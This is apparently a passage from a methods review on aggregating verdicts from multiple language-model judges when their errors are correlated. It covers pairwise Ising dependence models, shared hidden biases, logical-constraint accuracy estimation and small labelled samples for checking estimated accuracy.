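*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) combined the votes of six language models used as judges. The method fits a term for each pair of judges that measures how often they vote alike beyond what their accuracies explain. These terms can differ depending on which of the two possible labels is true, so the pattern of agreement can itself be evidence about the label. The method was fitted without labels and was more accurate than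 weighted voting on all three tasks, scoring 0.90 versus 0.82 on judging whether a passage answers a question, 0.79 versus 0.72 on toxic comments, and 0.68 versus 0.61 on faulty summaries.

Kohli is more pessimistic, finding that weighted voting and Dawid and Skene's method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent votes would achieve, even with access to the correct labels. These results are compatible, since both methods assume independence and the pairwise model doesn't. But a pairwise model still can't supply the missing independent votes, because it only discounts overlapping evidence.

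Any method based on verdicts alone also fails to identify an error that every signal shares. *CARE* (2026) analyses judges that respond to a second hidden factor besides quality, for example if they all score long answers higher. A method that allows for only one hidden factor then gives the judges biased weights, and the bias grows with the strength of the second factor relative to quality. Gorbett and colleagues prove that their check with opposite claims has the same limit. When two models accept the same claim and reject its opposite, an observer without labels sees the same thing whichever claim is true.

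Logical constraints can reveal some errors. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses the fact that if classifiers put one item in two mutually exclusive categories, at least one classification must be wrong. Its accuracy estimates came within a few percentage points of the true values on four datasets. But if the signals share an error that violates no constraint, this method can't reveal it.

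A small labelled sample can show that an estimated accuracy is too high. In the exact-copy example, the estimated accuracy is 100%, so a single mistake disproves it. A signal that is 80% accurate has a 96% chance of making at least one mistake in 14 labelled answers. With a correlation of 0.39, the estimated accuracy is 89% when the true accuracy is 80%, and about 110 labelled answers give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level.

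A user can also check the same sample directly for overlap, meaning answers that both the detector and the prior get wrong. If each is wrong on 20% of answers and their errors are independent, they should both be wrong on about 4 answers in 100. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the expected number is about 10. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating every pairing of model and judge against true answers, since the overlap differs from pair to pair. With 100 labels, a user can also use stacking, which doesn't assume that the errors are independent.
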